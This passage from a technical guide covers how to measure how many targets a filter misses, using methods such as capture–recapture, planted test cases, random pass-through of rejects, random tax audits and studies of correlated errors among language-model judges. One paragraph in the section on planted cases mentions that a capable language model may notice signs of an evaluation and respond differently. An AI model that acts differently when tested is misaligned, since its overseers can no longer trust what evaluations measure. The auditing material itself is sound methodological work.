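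Becker and colleagues scattered the known positives through the task instead. In one of their experiments, 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters, and their hit rate on the real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6% without a significant increase in false alarms. But in another experiment, with 160 students, people got no better at finding one letter when all the known positives were the other. Similarly, planting last year's phishing emails may not help an auditor spot this year's.

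Chen and Howe compared adding known positives with double reading, at equal workload. With known positives, one reader instead of two checked each image, and readers spent the time saved on extra images that always contained a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic experiment, readers found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they got better at telling images with a target from those without. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial.

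That trade is a good one for an audit, so auditors should lean towards flagging. A false alarm in breast screening means more tests for a healthy woman, but in an audit it takes a few minutes of a second reviewer's time.

By the same reasoning, the results of Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, look more useful for auditing than for a clinic. They falsely told some volunteers that they were missing about 40% of cancers when most people missed 20%. Those volunteers then missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms. It would be hard to keep lying to professional auditors, but an honest method, stressing the medical importance of the task, also helped. Signing a pledge to do one's best reduced misses in a letter search but not in mammograms.

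### Language models as auditors

A language model, such as the one Pinterest uses, can label far more items than people can. The extra labels reduce sampling error but not label error. If a model with the error rates above labeled all 980,000 discards, it would still flag 1,140 of them as misses.

People could recheck those 1,140 items and confirm 160. The model is then a second filter, and the 978,860 items it cleared are a new discarded pile. If people labelled 3,000 of those items without error and found no misses, up to about 977 could remain.

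Models have performed poorly in this role in the available measurements. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Jain and colleagues (2025) in which models judging other models' answers recognised fewer than 25% of the bad ones. In their own study of the ordering chatbot, the automated check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch and none of the 23 defects in another, although much of that failure came from how the company had connected the model's judgements to the check. Both results depend on the particular models and instructions used, and newer models may well do better, so a team that wants to use a model needs to measure the model's sensitivity on the team's own data.

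The team also has to measure the audit model's detection rate on the kind of items the filter misses. Suppose the audit model comes from the same developer as the filter and has learned from similar data. It recognises 80% of targets in a general test, but only 20% of the ones this filter misses. If the filter missed 200 targets, the audit model would find 40. The team would divide by 0.8, report 50 misses and calculate the filter's recall as 97%, and nothing in the audit would reveal the error.

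Human auditors can have the same problem in a milder form. Known targets usually come from the surfaced pile, so they were easy for the filter to detect and may be easy for people too. Auditors' sensitivity measured on these targets is therefore likely to be higher than their sensitivity to the targets the filter discarded.

### Hiding the filter's verdict

Auditors who see that the filter scored an item 0.01 have a reason to agree with the filter, and a model given the score in its instructions may also agree. If they defer to the filter, they will miss the wrongly discarded items that the audit is meant to find.

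Knowing the outcome can also push labels the other way. When radiologists review earlier scans of women later diagnosed with cancer, they judge that 10% to 35% of the cancers had been missed. Evans and colleagues note that this figure depends partly on whether the reviewers know about the later diagnosis.

Blind labelling removes the filter's score, verdict and explanation before the auditors see an item. But auditors will still expect junk if they know that every item was discarded, so the team can mix in items that the filter surfaced. In the worked example, adding 3,000 random surfaced items to 3,000 discards would raise the share of targets from 0.02% to about 4.5%, and auditors could no longer guess where an item came from. The team can also use the extra labels to measure how often the original reviewers marked a target as irrelevant.

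However, blinding doesn't make people accurate. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators independently label 80 chatbot conversations with all automated verdicts removed. One flagged 15 as defective and the other flagged 9, with 8 in common. They agreed on 90% of the conversations, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When defects are rare, most of the raw agreement comes from conversations that neither annotator flagged.

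### When experts disagree about the target

Seven of the eight disagreements between those annotators were real defects that one of them had overlooked, so a second look could settle them. But two recruiters who disagree about whether an applicant is qualified may both have read the application carefully and value experience differently. A third opinion would produce a majority without showing that either recruiter was mistaken.

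Sensitivity and false-alarm rates then have no meaning until someone chooses a standard, and the choice can change recall a great deal. Suppose a résumé filter surfaces 100 of 1,000 applicants, and three recruiters independently label those 100 and a random 300 of the 900 it discarded:

| Who counts as qualified | Among the surfaced | In the sample of discards | Estimated in the whole pile | Estimated recall |
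|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants all three accept | 40 | 6 | 18 | 69% |
| Applicants at least two accept | 60 | 15 | 45 | 57% |
| Applicants at least one accepts | 80 | 45 | 135 | 37% |

All three figures are correct answers to different questions. A team that keeps only the majority vote would report 57% and never learn how much the figure depends on borderline applicants. It is better to keep every recruiter's label and publish the range. The team should also choose its main definition before labelling starts, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick the one that gives 69%.

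Agreement among experts doesn't guarantee a correct label either. Ott and colleagues point out that people are close to chance at telling fake hotel reviews from genuine ones and tend to believe what they read. A panel could therefore unanimously accept a fake. To get labels they could trust, the researchers who built the classifier paid people to write fake reviews.

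## Second detectors and planted cases

An auditor can also measure recall by starting with known targets and checking how many the filter surfaced. The targets can come from a second detector that searches the same stream, or the auditor can make targets and insert them into the stream.

### Estimating the total from an overlap

Suppose a second detector searches all 1,000,000 items in the worked example, and people confirm that 1,000 of the items it flags are targets. The filter surfaced 900 of those 1,000. If those 1,000 are typical of all targets, the filter's recall is about 90%. The filter surfaced 1,800 targets in total, so the stream contains about 1,800 ÷ 0.9 = 2,000 targets.

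Ecologists use the same reasoning to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a later catch carries a mark. The result is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of targets each detector found, and m is the number both found. Engineers have also used this method, called capture–recapture, on software. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with estimating how many defects are left by treating the defects each inspector finds as one "capture".

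The formula tends to give too high a number in small samples, and it fails when the two lists have nothing in common. Chapman's correction fixes both problems:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Chapman's formula gives 1,999.9 in the worked example, so it makes little difference there. If one detector found 12 targets and the other found 8, with none in common, the original formula would divide by zero, while Chapman's would give 116.

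The estimate appears very precise. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 15 targets, compared with 256 for a uniform sample of 3,000 discards. People also only need to label the items that the second detector flags.

Auditors do have to label the second detector's finds carefully. If 100 harmless discards stayed on its list by mistake, the list would have 1,100 entries and the overlap would still be 900. The estimate would rise from 2,000 to 2,200, and the apparent number of misses would double from 200 to 400. Ecologists who identify animals from genetic samples have the same problem with "ghosts", nonexistent animals that laboratory errors add to the data and that are never caught again.

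### What shared blind spots do to the estimate

The calculation assumes that the second detector is no more likely to find targets the filter surfaced than targets it missed. This assumption fails when both detectors struggle with the same items. If the overlap in the example is 950 instead of 900, the estimate falls to about 1,895, and the auditor would report 95 misses when there are still 200.

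It takes only a weak correlation to do this. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake. Applied to missed targets, it is

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of targets that each detector misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. In the worked example p₁ is 0.1 and p₂ is 0.5. The filter's true recall is 90% in every row of this table:

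| Correlation between misses | Overlap | Estimated targets | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.17 | 850 | 2,118 | 318 | 85% |
| 0 | 900 | 2,000 | 200 | 90% |
| 0.17 | 950 | 1,895 | 95 | 95% |
| 0.26 | 978 | 1,840 | 40 | 98% |
| 0.33 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 0 | 100% |

With these miss rates, the correlation can be at most 0.33. At that value, the second detector finds nothing that the filter missed, so the filter looks perfect.

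You can't detect this mistake from the margin of error, which shrinks as the detectors share more blind spots. With an overlap of 950, the standard error drops from 15 to about 9, and the 95% interval around the wrong estimate runs from roughly 1,876 to 1,913.

Detectors that share no data or code can still have correlated misses, because some targets are harder to find than others. Suppose there are 1,000 easy targets and 1,000 hard ones. The filter surfaces all the easy targets and 80% of the hard ones, while the second detector finds 70% of the easy targets and 30% of the hard ones. Within each group the two work independently, but their combined overlap is 940, which gives an estimate of 1,915 targets. If the auditor can tell the two groups apart, estimating each one separately gives the correct total of 2,000.

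The error can also go the other way, as in the table's first row. A team that builds its second detector specifically to catch what the filter misses will get too small an overlap and overestimate the misses. If that detector searches only the discards, there is no overlap at all, and its confirmed finds give only a minimum number of misses.

Since the correlation is unknown, an auditor can report a range for the filter's total misses. The two lists don't show how many targets both detectors missed. If the detectors are independent, that number is a × b / m, where a is the number of targets only the filter found, b is the number only the second detector found, and m is the number both found. If they share blind spots, the number is larger by a factor called the odds ratio. With an overlap of 950, the filter's total misses, including those the second detector found, are 95 at an odds ratio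 of 1, about 139 at 2, and about 229 at 4. The true odds ratio in this example is about 3.4. An auditor can't estimate it from the two lists, so has to justify the chosen range with other evidence or arguments.

### Chao's estimator for several searchers

With more than two searchers, one can count how many of them found each target. If many targets turned up only once and few turned up twice, a lot more probably remain unseen. Chao's estimator turns this into a number:

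unseen targets = f₁² / (2 × f₂)

where f₁ is the number of targets that exactly one searcher found and f₂ the number that exactly two found.

The formula comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare events occur. If each target gets λ finds on average, the chances of zero, one and two finds are e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. Squaring the chance of one find and dividing by twice the chance of two gives e^(−λ), the chance of zero. If some targets are harder to find than others, Chao's estimator gives a lower bound: on average, its result is no larger than the true number of unseen targets.

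*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) uses the estimator to decide when a document review can stop. Four machine-learning models and a fifth searcher that picks documents at random replace the human searchers. Each suggests documents for a person to read, and the system records which of the five have found each relevant one.

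In one example, a collection of 2,481 documents contained 120 relevant ones. After 500 reading decisions, the system had found 92 of them, of which 40 were found by only one searcher and 33 by exactly two. The formula gives 40² ÷ (2 × 33), or about 24 unseen documents, for an estimated total of 116, with a 95% interval of 103 to 145.

The method was less reliable as a stopping rule. Bron and colleagues simulated 2,820 reviews on 94 collections and stopped each one when even the upper end of the interval implied a recall of 95%. Average recall was 95.9%, but only 70% of the reviews reached 95%. When the rule used the estimate instead of the upper end, only 10% reached it. There are two likely reasons. The system checked the rule after every ten decisions, which gave it many chances to stop on an estimate that happened to be too low. All four models also worked from the same word counts, so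 a relevant document with unusual wording could rank low in each of them.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

A second language model is the easiest second detector to get, but a good deal of evidence now suggests that it will share many of the first one's errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better models alone therefore probably won't solve the problem.

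The same study had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared the ratings with human ones. The errors of average-accuracy models from different companies correlated at about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings, because an odd human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, using 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. All nine were wrong on 51 items. Independent models with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Kohli summarises the result as a number of effective votes,

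k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.39, nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of extra judges with the same correlation could bring this above 2.6. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure.

Choosing a second model from another developer helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 15 open-weight models to tell true claims from false ones, then tested the models in pairs. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered more than whether the two were related. In the worked example, the remaining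 correlation of 0.26 would still hide four-fifths of the misses from capture–recapture.

Two detectors can raise independent false alarms and still tend to miss the same cases. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested pairs of detectors for AI-written text. On 1.77 million human-written pages, two detectors wrongly flagged 5,278 pages in common, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. But on AI-written text, their misses had correlations of 0.27 and 0.18 in two test sets. A team that checked only false alarms, the errors it normally sees, would have wrongly concluded that the detectors were independent.

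Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had four models search 15,600 company filings for the numerical limits that lenders impose on borrowers. Other models then read a sample of the filings in full, and Gun settled their disagreements. About 5% of the filings that none of the four had flagged contained such a limit, and all four had missed about one in eight of the filings with a limit.

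Gun traced all 16 sampled misses to rules that the four models shared. In five cases, keyword rules had left the relevant passage out of the models' input. In another, all four models found the right sentence, but a rule for checking quotations rejected their answers because the sentence ran across a page break. For filings that all four models had rejected, a standard statistical model that estimates accuracy from agreement put the chance of being a target below 0.01%, but about 5% of them were targets.

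### Finding a more independent source

Gun's result suggests first separating the second detector's pipeline from the filter's. The second detector should get the raw stream, including whatever the filter's early rules discarded, and should have its own instructions and method of extracting text. Otherwise it can only find misses that occurred after the shared steps.

A second record can help more if it is a different kind from the first. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture–recapture to estimate how many of AI agents' actions were missing from their logs. Because two of the logs lost records in the same outages, comparing them gave a Chapman interval that contained the true count in only 10 of 277 test runs. When Theodoro instead compared the logs with a record of what the agents had changed by the end of the run, the same formula's interval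 contained the true count in 250 runs, and a method with wider intervals did so in 269. In a separate simulation, logs lost somewhat more of the actions that the final record couldn't show. The intervals then contained the true count only 19% of the time, although they were barely wider than before.

A different method can also find different targets, but it usually adds false alarms. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) compared a conventional classifier for money laundering with a language model. Of the 433 selected transactions that only the language model judged correctly, 410 were illicit ones that the classifier had missed. The classifier had given this group an average score of 0.13, far below its threshold of 0.80, so sampling just under the threshold would have found few of them. But the language model also flagged 2,064 harmless transactions that the classifier had cleared, and people would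 have to check those by hand in an audit.

Reports from people are often the most independent source available. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. OpenAI has compared its monitoring of AI agents with reports from employees.

Human reports have their own bias when the filter affects what people see. If moderators remove surfaced posts within minutes, few users get the chance to report them, while missed posts stay up for weeks and collect complaints. The overlap between surfaced posts and reported posts will then be too small, and the filter will look worse than it is. The auditor can avoid this by counting only reports made before anyone acted on the filter's decision.

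### When the filter surfaced every independent find

An auditor who has only a few dozen independent finds can skip the estimate of the total and bound recall directly. If the filter surfaces a share R of targets, the chance that it surfaced all k of them is R^k. Setting this equal to the tolerated chance of error α gives

R ≥ α^(1/k)

If the filter surfaces all 30 finds, its recall is at least 90.5% with 95% confidence. If it misses one of the 30, the exact binomial lower bound falls to about 85%. With 59 finds, all surfaced, the bound is 95%, and with 299 it is 99%. Cormack and Grossman's rule for stopping a legal review uses the same calculation with 10 documents.

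The formula doesn't include the size of the discarded pile or the prevalence, so the auditor can compute the bound without knowing either. But the finds must be a random sample of the targets in question. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that targets found by reviewing surfaced items don't qualify, since the filter caught all of them by definition. The auditor also can't decide which finds to keep after seeing whether the filter caught them.

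The bound covers only the kinds of target that the source can detect. Suppose employees forward 30 phishing emails and the filter had surfaced every one. The filter is then probably good at surfacing phishing that employees recognise, but the sample excludes the emails that fooled them. If those make up half of all phishing and the filter misses every one, its overall recall could be as low as 45%, even though it surfaced all 30 forwarded emails.

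### How planted cases work

An auditor with no second source can create targets and plant them in the filter's input. If the filter keeps all 30 planted cases, the auditor gets the same 90.5% lower bound on recall, but only for targets of the planted kind. In the worked example, guaranteeing 90% recall with a random sample of the discards takes about 14,680 clean labels, and would take about ten times as many if targets were ten times rarer. The auditor would still need only 30 planted cases, which need no labeling because the auditor already knows what they are.

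The auditor can build planted cases by adapting old incidents, rewriting real targets, or asking specialists to imitate an attacker or a strong applicant. Someone who didn't work on the filter should confirm that each case is a target. The auditor also needs harmless items made in the same way. If the filter surfaces those too, it may be reacting to signs that an item is artificial.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) shows why such controls matter. In the study, language models checked 240 answer keys, in versions with two wrong entries added, two correct entries removed, or no changes. The largest model caught 86% of the wrong entries but restored only 38% of the missing ones. It also proposed more than five additions on average to the unchanged keys, so some of that 38% may have come from guessing.

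Auditors should plant cases where real items enter, before any early rules, and at ordinary times. They can then score each case at every stage through to the end. If an auditor plants 100 cases, the filter surfaces 90, and reviewers recognise 72 of those, then the filter's recall is 90% and the recall of the whole process is 72%.

Afterwards the auditor has to remove the planted cases, so that a planted break-in doesn't trigger a real investigation and a planted applicant doesn't take an interview slot from a real applicant. The auditor also has to keep the cases out of the statistics on real items and the training data. A filter trained on last month's planted cases will recognise them this month, and its measured recall will rise even if it has become no better at finding real targets.

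### Airport screening and fictitious job applicants

Airports plant test cases every day using threat image projection, which inserts prerecorded X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the images of passengers' bags and records whether the security officer notices them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) that many countries require it, and that airports also use the scores to identify officers who miss too many threats. They found that the images sometimes look unrealistic because of visible artefacts or implausible combinations of bag and weapon.

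The projected images test only whether an officer spots a threat on a screen. Undercover tests cover the whole checkpoint, and the results can be far worse. In 2015 ABC News reported that US government investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts.

Researchers study hiring discrimination by planting fictitious job applications that are alike except for one feature, often a name that suggests the applicant's race. In the best-known study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 résumés. Those with typically White names got a callback 9.65% of the time and those with typically Black names 6.45%. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US employers and found a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

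These studies measure differences between groups very well, because researchers assign the names at random, but they don't measure recall. An employer who ignores a fictitious applicant may have had ten better ones, so a missing callback isn't necessarily a mistake. An outsider also can't tell whether software or a recruiter made the decision. An employer testing its own filter can reduce both problems by planting applicants its recruiters have already judged worth interviewing and looking up where each one dropped out.

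### Do the results carry over to real misses?

Suppose 1,800 of the 2,000 targets in the worked example resemble known attacks, and the filter surfaces 1,790 of them. The other 200 use a new method, and the filter surfaces only 10 of those. Overall recall is 90%. An auditor who builds planted cases from known attacks will measure a recall of about 99%, and planting more of them will only make that figure more precise.

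One remedy is to vary the cases. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a stress test that changes real targets in ways fixed in advance, such as paraphrasing, misspelling or simulated scanning errors. If the auditor picks one random variant for each of 300 targets and the filter surfaces them all, the auditor can be 97.5% confident that the filter loses at most about 1.2% of such variants on average. This guarantee covers only the changes the auditor listed. It also requires the starting targets to come from a random sample of all targets, because variants of surfaced items start from something the filter can already detect.

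Planted cases can't test for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, but a random sample of the discards can turn one up, because every item has a chance of being selected. This is the main reason not to replace random sampling with planted cases, however little work they take. Planted cases work better as a frequent test for known weaknesses, for instance after every change of model or threshold, alongside a slower random audit.

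In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built AI scanners to find flaws in tests of AI agents. The transcripts they collected contained few clear examples, so they altered some tasks to create flaws and used the results to develop the scanners. They left these artificial cases out of the final performance figures, which came from human judgements on unaltered tests.

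### Cases that look like tests

A planted case is a bad test if something reveals that it is artificial, even if it is otherwise a good target. Artificial items tend to resemble one another, to be tidier than real ones, or to lack the history of a real account or document. An airport officer may notice an artefact around a gun projected into an X-ray image before noticing the gun. A filter can pick up such signs without anyone intending it to, and a capable language model may detect signs of an evaluation and respond differently. In either case, the measured recall reflects how the system handles tests rather than real cases.

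The auditor can check for this by mixing planted cases with real targets and asking people, or a separate model, to tell them apart. If they do much better than chance, the planted cases need to be more realistic. If they can't, that is only mildly reassuring, because the filter may use signals they didn't notice. A more direct check is to compare the filter's recall on planted cases with its recall on independently found targets of the same kind. If it surfaces 99% of the planted cases but 80% of the real targets, the auditor should trust the 80% figure.

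## Acting on random rejects and waiting for outcomes

Audit labels and planted cases both require someone who can recognise a target item by looking at it, but nobody can tell from a rejected loan application whether the applicant would have repaid. This is the selective labels problem again. The direct solution is to accept some of the rejects at random and wait for their outcomes.

### Random pass-through

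In random pass-through, an organisation lets the filter decide as usual, then draws a small, known share of the rejects at random and treats them as accepted. Suppose a lender's filter accepts 4,000 of 14,000 applicants, and 2,440 of them repay. The lender also lends to a random 2% of the 10,000 rejects, and 44 of those 200 people repay. If π is the share passed through,

estimated misses = good outcomes among the passed rejects ÷ π

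Here that gives 44 ÷ 0.02, or 2,200 rejected applicants who would have repaid. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator with the same selection probability for everyone. The standard error is about 293. The filter's recall for good borrowers is about 53%, with a 95% range of roughly 47% to 60%. The lender can also add the 200 outcomes to its training data, each with a weight of 50, so that the next model has some evidence from below the threshold.

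The estimate is right only if staff treat the passed rejects like anyone else. An interviewer who knows that an applicant came from the reject pile may judge the answers more harshly. A loan officer who offers borrowers from the reject pile a smaller loan or a higher rate changes the outcome the lender wanted to measure.

The cost of finding one miss depends mostly on how common misses are. If e is the share of rejects who would have turned out well, L the loss on a bad acceptance and G the gain on a good one, then

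cost per discovered miss = ((1 − e) × L − e × G) / e

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) assumes an average small loan of $375 at 17.33% interest. If the lender recovers half of what a defaulter owes, a default costs it about $155 and a repaid loan earns it $65. When e is 22%, each good borrower found among the rejects costs about $485. The cost rises to about $2,900 when e is 5%, and would be about $775,000 at the worked example's elusion rate of 0.02%. Random pass-through is therefore practical only where misses are common or a wrong acceptance costs little.

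### Random loans and reject inference

Few researchers have had data from such an experiment. Kozodoi and colleagues got theirs from Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random. These customers got their loans without any scoring, according to *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), an earlier paper on the same data. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the 39,579 Monedo had accepted in the normal way.

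These figures give a rough estimate of how many good borrowers the filter rejected. Monedo had historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If the random and normal loans come from comparable applicants, between 16% and 27% of the rejects would have repaid, and the filter accepted between 36% and 72% of good borrowers (its recall). Most of that uncertainty comes from the wide range for the acceptance rate, since a sample of 1,967 gives the default rate to within about 2 percentage points.

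Most lenders use reject inference instead of running the experiment. They guess how the rejects would have behaved and train the model on the guesses. Kozodoi and colleagues trained models with nine such corrections and tested them on the random loans. The table shows some of the results. The default rate is for the applicants each model ranked safest, averaged over acceptance rates of 20% to 40%.

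| How the model treats rejects in training | Default rate among accepted | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Labels them all as defaulters | 31.4% | 0.668 |
| Labels them using a credit bureau's score | 25.1% | 0.798 |
| Ignores them | 23.9% | 0.798 |
| Gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the whole population | 23.5% | 0.804 |
| Labels only selected rejects (the paper's own method) | 22.1% | 0.817 |

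The first row shows the risk of recording every discard as a true negative. The paper's own method leaves out rejects who differ too much from accepted borrowers, labels those for which a simple model's predictions are most confident, and repeats this until performance stops improving. It improved results by only 1.8 percentage points, and Kozodoi and colleagues call reject inference a hard problem with modest rewards.

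They found a bigger problem in how lenders test their models. Tests on accepted borrowers alone typically misjudged a model's AUC by 0.12. Their alternative randomly labels each reject as defaulting or repaying, using the default probability from an existing scoring model, then calculates the AUC and averages it over many draws. This cut the error to 0.01. They estimate that when lenders lose half of a defaulted debt, better testing is worth about $29 a loan and better training about $3. Better testing is worth that much because it helps lenders choose how many applicants to accept.

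This method assumes that the existing scores are roughly right below the threshold. Monedo's evidently were, but the random loans were needed to establish that. Monedo also approved loans automatically, so the records probably contained nearly everything the decisions depended on. In simulations where staff overrode the model for reasons missing from the data, the method became less accurate, though it was still more accurate than testing on accepted borrowers alone.

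### Who bears the cost

About 1,300 of Monedo's random borrowers fell at least three months behind on their payments. Some of them would have got a loan anyway. The rest would have been refused, but were randomly selected for a loan and then struggled to repay it. A default can affect a person for years.

Rejected applicants who aren't drawn also have grounds for complaint. In the first example, about 2,150 of the 9,800 undrawn rejects would have repaid, and the lender now knows this but not who they are. A random draw at least gives every reject the same chance of a loan, which the filter did not. The draw is easier to defend if the lender uses the results to change the model or the threshold.

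A lender can reduce the harm by waiving late fees, or by excluding applicants for whom a loan would be plainly reckless. If it excludes applicants, the estimate covers only those who remained eligible. The lender can also tell all applicants in advance that it makes some decisions at random.

Interviewing a random reject is much less risky. It takes a few hours of the firm's time and an afternoon of the applicant's, although someone with a higher score may lose the slot. Some decisions, such as releasing a defendant whom a judge considers dangerous, are at the other extreme because a wrong acceptance could injure a third party. Few people would accept a lottery for those decisions, so researchers have to use variation that already exists.

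### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has run two audit programmes side by side, one that selects tax returns at random and one that selects them by score. The score is a filter, and nobody sees the misreporting in the returns it passes over. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), who worked with the agency on its audit data, describe both programmes in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*.

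The National Research Program audited a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, almost line by line. It grouped taxpayers by income and the credits they claimed, sampled within each group, and weighted the results to represent the whole country. Operational audits, which were meant to collect money, covered only specific issues and were more likely to involve returns with a high risk score.

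The IRS trained this risk score only on the random audits, so its training data never included returns that the score had helped select. This avoids the feedback loop that affects many retrained filters. The IRS also used the random audits in its official estimate of the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay. In 2019, it put the gap at $441 billion a year. Even these audits miss some misreporting that is hard to detect, so the IRS adjusts the figures to account for it.

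Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers, and the number of audits had been falling. Henderson and colleagues tested whether a single programme could both collect money and measure the tax gap. They treated the returns randomly audited from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, and simulated different ways of choosing which returns to audit.

Always picking the tax returns with the highest predicted underpayment brought in a lot of money but gave a badly biased estimate of total underpayment. Replacing even a small share of these picks with random ones removed much of the bias, though without any guarantee. Henderson and colleagues therefore designed a method that groups returns by predicted risk, picks riskier groups more often, and then picks a return at random from the chosen group. Every return has a known chance of selection, so the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of total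 underpayment is unbiased. The method found about as much money as the others, but its estimates varied more.

### Exploring under-sampled applicants

A filter can also look for misses among the cases it has the least data on. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) tested this on 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in consulting, finance and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and 90% of the interviews they granted didn't lead to a hire.

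The researchers compared two models. The conventional one ranks applicants by their predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring one adds a bonus:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × bonus

The bonus is larger the more an applicant's characteristics differ from those in the training data. The model roughly ranks people by how good they could plausibly be, so someone with an unusual background can rank above someone with a more common one and the same prediction. Both models started with applications from 2016 and 2017, then went through those from January 2018 to April 2019, retraining after every 100 applicants.

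| | Company's recruiters | Conventional model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Share of those selected who would be hired | 10% | 32% (estimated) | 27% (estimated) |

Both models seem to have found many good applicants whom the recruiters had turned down. The two estimates come from reweighting the applicants who got interviews by how likely recruiters were to interview someone with a similar résumé. In random pass-through the organisation sets these probabilities, but here the researchers had to estimate them. They also had to assume that recruiters didn't act on anything missing from the data, which is plausible because the recruiters never met the applicants and saw mostly the same standardised information.

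Exploration didn't lead to better hires during the 16 months. The conventional model did slightly better at first, and by the end the two were level. The exploring model had an advantage in a simulation in which Li and colleagues made Black applicants steadily more likely to succeed. It detected the change much sooner, because the conventional model selected too few Black applicants for the change to show in its data.

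The study was retrospective, which limited what either model could learn. If the exploring model chose 50 theatre majors and recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it could learn only from those five. Whether an applicant was hired was also the company's own decision, and only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the initial training period had job performance ratings.

An exploring filter can find misses, but an auditor can't use its picks to estimate how many there are. The filter always picks the applicants with the highest scores, so the rest have no known chance of selection and the auditor can't weight the results. Henderson and colleagues included a similar bonus-based method in their tax simulations, and its estimates of total underpayment were biased. A team that wants to both find misses and estimate their number can let the model fill some places by exploring and fill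 the others at random.

### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

The same company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency granted interviews 50% more often than one at the 25th, yet the people whom lenient recruiters interviewed were about as likely to be hired as those interviewed by stricter recruiters.

When applicants are assigned to recruiters at random, differences in strictness alone reveal misses. Suppose a strict recruiter interviews 40 of 1,000 applicants, a lenient one interviews 60 of another 1,000, and the company hires 10% of the people each interviews. The company then hires four people from the strict recruiter's pile and six from the lenient one's. Random assignment makes the piles alike on average, so the strict recruiter probably rejected about two people per thousand whom the company would have hired.

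Lakkaraju and colleagues turned this idea into a way to test an algorithm, called contraction, in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Suppose each judge in a court decides on 1,000 randomly assigned defendants. The most lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 fail to return for trial. A stricter judge releases 700, of whom 84 fail to return. Contraction then works as follows:

1. Take the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released. The court knows how each of these cases turned out.
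2. Have the algorithm rank them by risk, and remove the riskiest 200.
3. Count the failures among the 700 who are left, and compare them with the stricter judge's 84.

If 60 of the remaining 700 failed to return, the algorithm did better than the stricter judge at the same release rate. This comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done, and it also works when judges react to things that aren't in the data, such as a defendant's manner in court.

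Contraction depends on several assumptions:

- Cases reach decision-makers at random, or as good as at random.
- The choice of decision-maker affects the outcome only through the decision itself. If lenient judges also sent reminders about court dates, their defendants would look safer than they are.
- The most lenient decision-maker has handled enough cases to give a stable count.
- The algorithm would mostly reject the same people as the most lenient decision-maker. If it would have released many of the 100 whom that judge jailed, their outcomes are still unknown.

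Contraction also can't test a policy more generous than the most lenient person in the data. In *A Causal Approach for Selective Labels*, Mathioudakis considers the need for judges at each leniency level its major drawback. This matters little in bail cases, where a lenient judge may release nearly everyone. But at a company that rejects 95% of applicants, even lenient recruiters turn most people away, and contraction gives no information about applicants whom every recruiter would reject.

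In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Chen, Li and Mao (2025) treat the choice of decision-maker as an instrument, a variable that shifts the decision without otherwise affecting the outcome. They work out when this determines a model's error rate exactly, and give upper and lower limits on the rate when it doesn't.

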